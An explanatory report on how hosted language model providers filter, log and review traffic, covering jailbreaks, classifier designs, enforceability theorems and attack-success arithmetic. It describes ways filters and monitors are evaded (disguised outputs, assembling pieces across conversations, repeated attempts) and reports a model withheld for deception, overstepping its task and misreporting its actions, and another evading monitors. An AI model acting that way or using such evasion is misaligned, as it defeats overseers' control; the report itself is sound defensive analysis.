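# Safety Filters and Chat Logs on Hosted Language Model Services

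## What a provider can check before release, during a chat and afterwards

A hosted language model service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs its model on computers that the provider controls. Users send text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the model itself, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produced. Other developers publish their weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run it, and distinguishes such models from those available only through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a provider's servers.

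A provider that hosts a language model receives each question as the customer asks it, can use software to check the question before any answer goes out, and can keep a copy of both. The publisher of a chemistry textbook, by contrast, doesn't know who opens the book or which pages they read.

A provider can enforce its safety rules at three points. It can train and test the model before release, run a program that checks requests and replies as they pass (a live filter), and review stored conversations (the log) afterwards. The log raises most of the privacy concerns because it holds text for weeks or longer, whereas a live filter needs it for only a few seconds. People who type medical worries or unreleased source code into a chat have reason to care who can read the log.

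### The path of one request

A request to find security holes in server software could come from the firm that runs the server or from someone who plans to break into it. The wording could be the same in both cases, which makes the request difficult for everyone involved to handle.

The provider checks the customer's account first, before any program processes the text. The account includes a name or an email address, a payment method, and perhaps a contract or a history of earlier trouble. The provider could prevent any misuse by turning the customer away, but it has almost no grounds for doing so with a new customer. More often, it uses the account to decide what kind of service the customer gets. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic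 offers some of its models only to partners it has approved.

The input filter runs next, checking the text of the request and usually the earlier turns of the same conversation. It can block the request or send it to a weaker model before any reply exists to leak. Without a reply to check, the filter has to estimate how much real help the model would give with the server request, and it has little evidence of who is asking or why.

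The conversation then goes to the model itself. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, so it may refuse or answer only the defensive part of a question. The model is usually the part of the system best able to judge what a task involves, but the user talks to it directly, and a determined user can try to persuade it to help. An input that gets a model to give help it should refuse is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful questions. Providers add separate filters largely because of this weakness, so that a user who has persuaded the model still has to get past a second program.

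An output filter checks both the question and the answer, so it can assess what help the answer would give. It can withhold the reply, but many services display replies a few words at a time, and there the filter can only cut a reply off after the user has read the beginning.

Models in 2026 also run commands, browse websites and edit files, sometimes for hours, and each action gives the provider another chance to step in. Whenever someone outside OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra with tools, the company monitors the model for misbehaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when an action is flagged in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review it, while a flagged task that came through the API stops. This is presumably because API requests often come from a program, with no person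 there to ask.

The provider cannot take back a reply once it has been delivered. If the request about the server came from an attacker, the attacker now has a list of the server's security holes.

The service may then log the full request and reply, or only data derived from them, such as the filter's scores. The retention period is how long it keeps the log. Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider keeps no requests or replies after serving them, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic now keeps 30 days of traffic by default for its most capable models.

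After a chat, the provider can review the log. Software usually screens it first, and a person reads only what the software flags. The log shows patterns that a single request does not. One question about server software means little, but forty from one account, each about a different company's servers, look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives this as the reason for storing the data, because some attacks and larger campaigns of espionage and extortion become visible only across multiple requests. Review can lead to a ban, a better filter, a warning to a victim or a report to the police, all of which affect later requests. The provider's evidence grows from the account check, when it has the least but could still stop everything, to the log review, when it has the most but the harm may already have happened.

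### What a test can tell and what a filter can

Providers can check a model in several ways before release, and OpenAI used most of them on GPT-6 Astra. Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests and for continuing to decline under pressure. Capability tests measure what the model could do if it tried, and compare the result with a preset threshold. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's top threshold for computer security, if it can use the right tools to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach it. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker. OpenAI retried the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

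These checks all judge a fixed model on a sample of prompts. One of OpenAI's tests simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is large enough for a useful comparison but small beside the traffic of a popular service. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, the chance that 54,000 random tests show even one case is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^54,000, or about 5%. A service that handles ten million requests a day would see the same failure about ten times a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble what users ask, which is generous because people who want to misuse a model look for prompts that the testers did not think of.

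A live filter has no sampling problem of this kind, since it checks the requests people actually send. When it misclassifies one, the provider can correct the filter without changing the model, whereas changing the model's own refusals requires more training and another round of tests. The provider can also set the filter differently for different customers.

The two kinds of check overlap. Developers also test their filters before release. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. The stricter refusals that OpenAI reserves for high-risk users also combine the two kinds, because OpenAI trained the behaviour into the model and information about the account switches it on.

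Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible". It aims for its filters to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Catching them requires some record of what people have tried, so the filters' design already relies on the log.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model at the same price, and only the safeguards differ. In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes the safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

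Fable 5 works alongside a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or what looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing product, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. An ordinary customer who asks for vulnerabilities in server software therefore gets an answer from Opus 4.8. A partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, can ask Mythos 5 the same question and get the model's full capabilities. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

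Rerouting is gentler than refusal, because a researcher with an innocent question still gets a decent answer. It limits harm only as long as the weaker model can't complete the high-risk requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also show how little a provider can learn about a finished product from a pre-release check. Anthropic ran its alignment assessment, which tests whether the model itself deceives or goes along with misuse, on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would score about the same because both use the same underlying model. That inference is fair for the model's conduct, but it doesn't cover what a stranger can get out of each product, which differs greatly. In Anthropic's tests, which included no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept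 Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges that most questions on biology and chemistry go to the weaker model, including harmless ones. It wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and preferred safeguards that were too broad to safeguards with gaps. It said it would narrow them after launch, which it could promise because the classifiers are separate from the model. Anthropic could also withdraw the model entirely, and at one point it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then later restored it.

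The arrangement has become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also lists a 5.2 pair from November.

### When OpenAI withheld a model

OpenAI faced a comparable problem that summer and solved it in much the same way. In August it announced that, after capability testing, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 3 September OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, relying in large part on live safeguards to address the danger.

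On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

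OpenAI's published remarks do not explain why it didn't release the model behind filters, as it did the previous version, but the nature of the fault suggests a reason. A filter can recognize help with hacking by its subject matter, but a model can overstate what it has done in any task, including a routine request to fix a spreadsheet. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the model's account with its actions every time. OpenAI does run roughly this kind of monitoring, but treats it as an additional layer and calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever". It had also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to. On that evidence, it would have been unwise to rely on live monitoring to contain a more deceptive model.

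Withholding a model from everyone outside the company is the most complete form of enforcement, but it prevents users from benefiting from the model as well as being harmed by it. A live filter lets the provider refuse one request in a thousand and serve the rest.

### Detection, false alarms and storage in numbers

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both rates are easy to misread when harmful items are rare.

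Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Each day the filter flags 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of the day's 10,089 flags are correct. If each flag took two minutes to review, checking them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour days.

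Perfect detection would barely change this, since it would add only ten correct flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, leaving about 1,000 false alarms and making one flag in twelve correct. This partly explains why providers work so hard to reduce false alarms, and why human review (a person reading logged conversations) usually comes only after more software has reduced the number of flagged conversations.

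With a retention period of 30 days, the log holds 30 million requests at any moment. About 300 of them are harmful requests that the filter missed, at a rate of ten each day. The provider could still find these with a better filter or by searching for a newly discovered pattern. If every customer had zero data retention (ZDR), there would be nothing to search. The live filter would work as before, because ZDR governs storage and review. Anthropic states that traffic from customers with ZDR on its Fable models still passes through the live classifiers.

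The retention period also limits what a reviewer can find. If somebody sends one harmful request a week for ten weeks, a 30-day log never holds more than five of them at once. A reviewer who needs to see six to recognise the plan will miss it, unless an earlier flag led the provider to keep some of the records for longer.

Published figures seldom match these definitions neatly. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests, and includes both justified and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false positive rate. Since the classifiers deliberately cover most of biology and chemistry, a student's harmless question about cell division may trigger them and count as a success under the filter's own rule.

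### Models that nobody hosts

The measures described so far depend on traffic passing through the provider's servers. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing back, so its developer has no requests to filter, logs to review or accounts to close. The model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. The developer also can't suspend the model the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A company that rents out downloadable models on its own servers could filter its customers' requests, but customers who dislike that can switch to another host or run the model on their own machines.

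How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. He was probably measuring against Fable 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September, 93 days earlier, and Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, 177 days earlier. In general ability, then, the models available as free downloads in December roughly matched the best hosted services of that summer.

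Other measurements give longer gaps. In cybersecurity, one of the hardest areas for live filters, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best downloadable model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, since developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to public questions.

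Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which puts the lag at about 4.4 months, notes that one widely used index scores Fable 5 as deployed, with its fallback switched on. On restricted subjects, the score therefore partly measures Opus 4.8, the fallback model. The score fairly reflects what the public can use, but it probably understates the unfiltered model's lead in the fields that the filters cover.

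On any of these estimates, a filter on the best hosted model keeps a given ability out of general reach for three to ten months. That gives defenders with early access enough time to find and repair many flaws, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. How long the lead lasts depends partly on the filters, because competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. Each successful attempt could make similar abilities available without a filter sooner, which is why Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation as well as hacking and biology.

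## What mathematical theory says a filter can guarantee

Operating systems and firewalls were checking other software as it ran decades before anyone filtered a chatbot, and computer scientists worked out early what such checks can guarantee. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce on an arbitrary program by watching each step and halting the program just before it breaks a rule. The monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done with different inputs.

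A filter can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A safety property, in this narrow sense, is a rule that some specified bad thing never happens. More exactly, any run that breaks the rule does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, "never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. Once a program that has read a file tries to send a message, no later step can make the run acceptable, and the filter can stop the program at that point.

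The result follows from what the monitor can observe and when it must act. It observes only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. It can't look ahead, so it must reject an unacceptable partial run even if a later step would have repaired it, because the program might stop before that step. It must also act at a definite moment, so every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps. Together these requirements define a safety property.

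The rule "Every customer eventually receives what they paid for" fails the test because delivery could still come after any delay. A monitor can stop a seller from doing other business after taking payment, but halting the seller's program never makes it deliver. Rules against leaking secrets fail for a different reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in another run with a different secret.

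For a text filter, the run is a conversation and each step is a piece of text that the service delivers. A filter can enforce "never show the user any of these forty phrases". It can't enforce "always give a helpful answer", because it can only withhold unhelpful ones. It also can't enforce "never give worse advice to customers with foreign names", because checking that requires comparing one conversation with others. A provider could look for that kind of unfairness in a log of many conversations.

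Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider notes that a rule against keeping anyone waiting for more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A monitor must also have enough memory to store the past steps that the rule depends on, intercept every relevant step, and be protected from tampering by the program. A hosted service is well placed to meet most of these requirements, since all its text passes through the provider's servers, but memory is difficult. A rule about everything one person learns over a month applies to a run that lasts a month, so a filter that starts afresh with each conversation cannot enforce it.

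### Rules that no test can settle

A monitor also needs a test that can tell forbidden steps from permitted ones. Suppose a model can produce any finite text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if the rule is decidable. This means that some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct yes or no for every text. If the rule is undecidable, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

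A filter can always decide whether a text contains a phrase on a banned list, but no filter can decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates why with a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A checker can run it for a million steps, see nothing wrong, and still have no proof that it is safe. Pérez-Acle proved more generally that monitoring a program will eventually catch any violation of a prohibition, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program.

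A provider can avoid this problem when the harm is an action. A monitor can stop a program when it tries to delete a file, without having to predict the deletion from the code. Amer and colleagues proved that this gives perfect enforcement if the monitor observes every action and can block each one. This method doesn't work when the harm lies in the text itself. Once the user has read a set of instructions, the provider has no later step to block, so the filter must judge the meaning of the text before delivery.

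### Agents that send emails and move money

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, applies this theory to AI agents that use tools. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and never send anything after the user withdraws access. A program called a gate checks each proposed action before it happens. The actions are irreversible, so the gate has only one chance to check each one.

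Ray requires that the actions the gate lets through never break the rule, and that the gate leave all the agent's proposals alone if they all comply. The main theorem is that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and a certain kind of simple machine can recognise every sequence of actions that has not yet broken it. The machine has a finite set of states, a limited number of slots for storing data, and counters, such as a running total for each recipient. The transfer limit and the withdrawal rule both meet the theorem's conditions.

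Ray's gate cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." An agent that proposes a payment and then a confirmation has followed the rule, so the gate must let the payment through when it is proposed. But nothing at that point shows whether a confirmation will follow, and the gate cannot undo the payment if none does. Older theory allowed monitors that can enforce this rule by holding an action back and releasing it later. Ray's gate cannot hold back the payment, because that would interfere with an agent that was following the rule.

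The theorem assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to every factual question the rule depends on. The gate can check a transfer limit with arithmetic. Deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning, and in practice the gate would rely on another model for that, which will sometimes be wrong.

When the judge can make mistakes, the provider must trade missed violations against blocked harmless actions. For a fixed stream of proposals, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks. Combining judges that work from the same information cannot lower this minimum, but better information can, which is a reason to give the judge a customer's earlier requests as well as the latest one.

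A developer can also choose the judge's threshold to guarantee a low miss rate. Suppose a task has H actions and the developer accepts a probability δ that the task includes a missed violation. Holding the miss rate for each action to δ/H is enough, because the H chances of a miss then add up to at most δ. The developer sets the threshold using examples of known violations, so the guarantee holds only if future violations resemble those examples. Disguising a violation breaks that condition, and if disguise can raise the miss rate for each action by up to η, the bound becomes δ + Hη. In a hypothetical task of 20 actions, a 5% limit becomes 25% if disguise adds one percentage point to the miss rate for each action.

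Meeting the guarantee can also require blocking so much that the filter is no longer useful. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to a 5% limit on a small test set, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

### Judging meaning, and wholes made of permitted parts

Providers mostly define what they want to block by its meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that no filter can enforce such rules completely. They began with Rice's theorem (1953), under which a rule is undecidable if it sorts programs purely by what they do and permits some while forbidding others. Language models write programs, so the theorem applies directly to a filter meant to catch every malicious program.

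Amer and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real services, because computers have finite memory and replies have a maximum length. They point out that a length limit makes the list of forbidden texts finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. But they also show that, for an undecidable rule, no general method can produce that filter from the length limit.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user requests, and that the filter cannot determine which rewritings the reader can reverse. It also counts a text as forbidden if the reader can turn it back into a forbidden one. Under these assumptions, the provider must permit every text or forbid every text, because any permitted text might be a forbidden one rewritten.

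The theorem depends largely on how it defines a forbidden text. Under that definition, even a bus timetable is suspect, because some reader might have a way to turn it into something forbidden. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, so a perfect filter for replies of limited length is possible under their definition but not under that of Glukhov and colleagues. Glukhov and colleagues also note that models often made mistakes when they rewrote text, though that limit has weakened now that models routinely run code. Their strict result covers filters that check only the output. An output filter on a hosted service can usually check the user's request as well, and a strange request for rewriting may itself be grounds for refusal.

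Their result about combining permitted parts into a harmful whole is simpler and, for a hosted service, probably more important. A user may be able to collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something the provider would have blocked. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect this, however accurate it is, because it lacks the other pieces. The argument does not depend on an undecidable rule or on perfect rewriting.

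But the user must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. A model that supplies only single letters gives no help, because the user must already know the forbidden text to assemble them. This approach therefore helps an expert who wants to save time more than it helps a beginner. Glukhov and colleagues recommend that providers treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. In Schneider's terms, monitoring a user across conversations lengthens the run until it contains the whole plan.

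### When the filter is weaker than the model

Providers usually filter with models much smaller than the main model, because a filter of the same size would add delay and a lot of cost. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what this difference in computing power allows an attacker to do.

According to one theorem on input filters, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of hostile prompts that lead the model to produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these hostile prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long series of computing steps to solve, even for someone with many machines.

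A second theorem covers output filters. For any model, there exist another model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model did. The harm may appear only after the answer has left the service, once someone has put more work into using it than the filter could put into checking it.

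Both theorems prove that such a model exists, but they don't show that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their input theorem may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked contrived have caused real losses, including a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger defence, which is that a regulator imposing a filter from outside needs it to work on every model, so a single counterexample matters. This argument is good for regulators but weaker for a provider, which has a particular model to protect and holds its weights. The provider can build a filter that uses the model's internal workings, and the theorems don't cover such filters. The paper also concludes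 that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. That goes beyond what was proved, since the theorems give no figure for how often a filter with fewer resources fails on a real model.

The input theorem also assumes that the filter is fast. A live filter has to be fast because a user is waiting, but a provider reviewing a log can use as much computing time on a request as the model did, or more. The theorem does not apply to such a review, but the review happens after the user has received the answer.

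### What a worst-case proof leaves open

The usual reply to these results is that a worst-case proof doesn't show how much effort an attacker needs. Even if no filter is perfect, a filter could still stop almost everyone who tries to get past it.

Amer and colleagues show that an undecidable rule doesn't force a filter to have a high average error rate. For any rule and any pattern of everyday use, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set never lets a forbidden text through, and on average it wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand. Such a filter always exists, but nobody has a general method for building one.

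Pérez-Acle reached a similar view by experiment. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare, and only programs designed to defeat the checker produced them reliably.

Average error is only part of the answer, however, because people who misuse a model look for difficult cases. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss from one use of the model at α × σ × λ or more, where α is the chance that the user is hostile, σ the chance that a hostile user gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the least damage that such an answer does. A filter can keep σ at zero by blocking everything. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable rule, any filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block some harmless texts. For a filter that blocks less, the impossibility theorems don't establish whether σ is one in ten or one in a million. Estimating it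 requires tests, such as the 1,000 hours of paid attacks on Claude Fable 5.

Simple arithmetic can nevertheless show what a given error rate would mean. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

### A billion requests

Suppose a service receives N requests, a share h of them harmful. Its filter has detection rate d and false positive rate f. It then raises N × h × d correct flags and N × (1 − h) × f false ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

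hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

N has dropped out, so the share is the same for a small service as for a large one.

Now suppose the service receives a billion requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. It then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests and 499,995 of the 999,990,000 harmless ones. About 1 in 57 of these 508,995 flags is correct, or 1.8%.

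This filter flags a much smaller share of harmless requests than the one in the earlier example, which flagged 1%, but harmful requests are also ten times rarer here. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. A provider could reasonably send all 509,000 flagged requests to a slower check or a weaker model, but could not reasonably close 509,000 accounts because of them.

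Running a second filter on the flagged requests helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as the rest of the account's history. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 8,100 of the correct flags and only about 250 of the false ones, so 97% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two filters that check the same text will often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a chemistry student's question. If the second filter repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 250,000 would remain, and only 3% of the remaining flags would be correct.

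### A thousand attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and a monitor flags each attempt with probability q = 0.5, whether or not it succeeds. The monitor flags an attempt after the user has read the reply, so a flagged success still counts.

If the provider does nothing with the flags, only p matters. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

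1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a thousand attempts, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

Now suppose the provider closes the account at the first flag. Let S be the chance that the account ever gets a harmful answer. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails and the monitor doesn't flag it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), the user is back at the start with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives

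S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With these numbers, S is 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.2%, because the account lasts about two attempts on average and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

Closing an account after a flag reduces the chance of success far more here than withholding the flagged reply does. If a live filter withheld every flagged reply but never closed an account, each attempt would succeed with probability 0.0005, and a user who made a thousand attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

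But the user can open new accounts. With m accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − S)^m, which is 18% for 100 accounts. About 500 accounts would bring it back to 63%. The protection therefore depends on how hard opening an account is and whether the provider can tell that several accounts belong to one person. If the provider linked the 100 accounts in groups of ten and closed each group at its first flag, the chance would fall to 2%.

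These formulas assume that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested the first formula on repeated attempts at mathematics problems and on jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted individual prompts. For most models, however, the average success rate over all prompts rose much more slowly, because a few very difficult prompts needed many more attempts. Suppose one of ten harmful questions has a success rate of 1% per attempt and the other nine never succeed. The average rate is still 0.1%, but after a thousand attempts at each question the user has answers to about 10% of them, whereas the formula predicts 63%.

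The flags may not be independent either, in which case the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. A filter that misses one phrasing will probably miss it again. Suppose the monitor flags every attempt by half of the attackers and never flags the other half, who have found a phrasing it doesn't recognise. The average flag rate is still 50%. But attackers in the second group keep their accounts for all thousand attempts, and 63% of them succeed. The overall success rate is therefore about 32%, compared with 0.2% from the formula.

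Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A block can change later attempts even when no person learns from it. Ray gives a version of the repeated-attempt formula for agents and says that it fails once the gate's decisions affect later proposals. In paired runs of 389 tasks with and without a gate, the gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it.

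Closing an account at the first flag also penalizes innocent customers. At the 0.05% false positive rate from the billion-request example, a customer who sends a thousand harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If the provider waits for a third flag, that customer's chance of losing the account falls to 1.4%. The attacker with one account then gets about six attempts instead of two, and a 0.6% chance of success. This is a much better trade-off, but the provider has to count flags for as long as the account exists. The 1.4% also assumes that false flags occur at random, whereas a toxicologist whose everyday questions resemble harmful ones could get three in a morning.

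## Controlled tests of filters on live requests

The last few examples used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers run a filter on collections of harmful and harmless requests and count its mistakes, or they pay people to attack it and record how long the attacks take. The results depend a lot on how much of the conversation the filter can read.

### What each kind of filter reads

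An input classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples to score requests for harm, and the service blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Another kind of classifier reads a written policy along with the request and reasons about whether the request breaks it, so the provider can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model of this kind, which can take a lot of time and computing power and can still be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

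Models write their replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an output classifier can score the reply again every few tokens. A classifier that receives only the reply will have difficulty judging one like "yes, but use twice as much", which could refer to a cake recipe or to something harmful.

An exchange classifier reads both sides. It scores the request first, then scores the reply as it grows, with the request still in view.

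An activation probe takes a model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes to produce a token, and they carry information about what the text means. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model can add a probe, because customers who use it through an API can't see the activations.

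A server that uses probes must match each score to the right user, which is difficult because it writes replies to many users at once, in a shared batch whose members keep changing. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to do this and to hold back text until the required checks have finished. When they left out the part that ties each score to its request, the server released 878 replies that the same safety policy otherwise refused. With the software working, a probe on the small Qwen3-4B model cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 39.4% to 3.3%, while false refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The attacks were not designed to defeat this probe, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

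### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most of these systems now use two stages. A fast filter scores everything and passes doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the provider can set the first threshold low and catch more harmful requests.

In one of Anthropic's designs, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. If checking all traffic with the second classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious next step is to reduce its compute, and using a probe for that stage reduces it to almost nothing.

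After the second stage confirms a flag, the service can refuse the request, cut off the reply or hand the conversation to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. But according to the newsletter Natural20, software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a blocked response unless its developer has set up the handover.

A provider could also weaken the answer without telling the user. Anthropic initially planned to do this for a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models, but reversed the decision within 48 hours after heavy criticism, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to find the filter's boundary. But an honest customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter or the model caused it, which seems a serious drawback for a general-purpose product.

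### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the filters with the most published testing. The company trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what to allow and block. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier on the input and another on the output. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which was too much for comfortable everyday use.

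Another weakness was that each classifier read only one side of the conversation, which let red-teamers disguise harmful content. The disguises also made the model less useful to them. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one method and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues took this difference as a warning that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

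The successor, published in January 2026, came out of a series of designs tested in roughly the same way. Red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model. A method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

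| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
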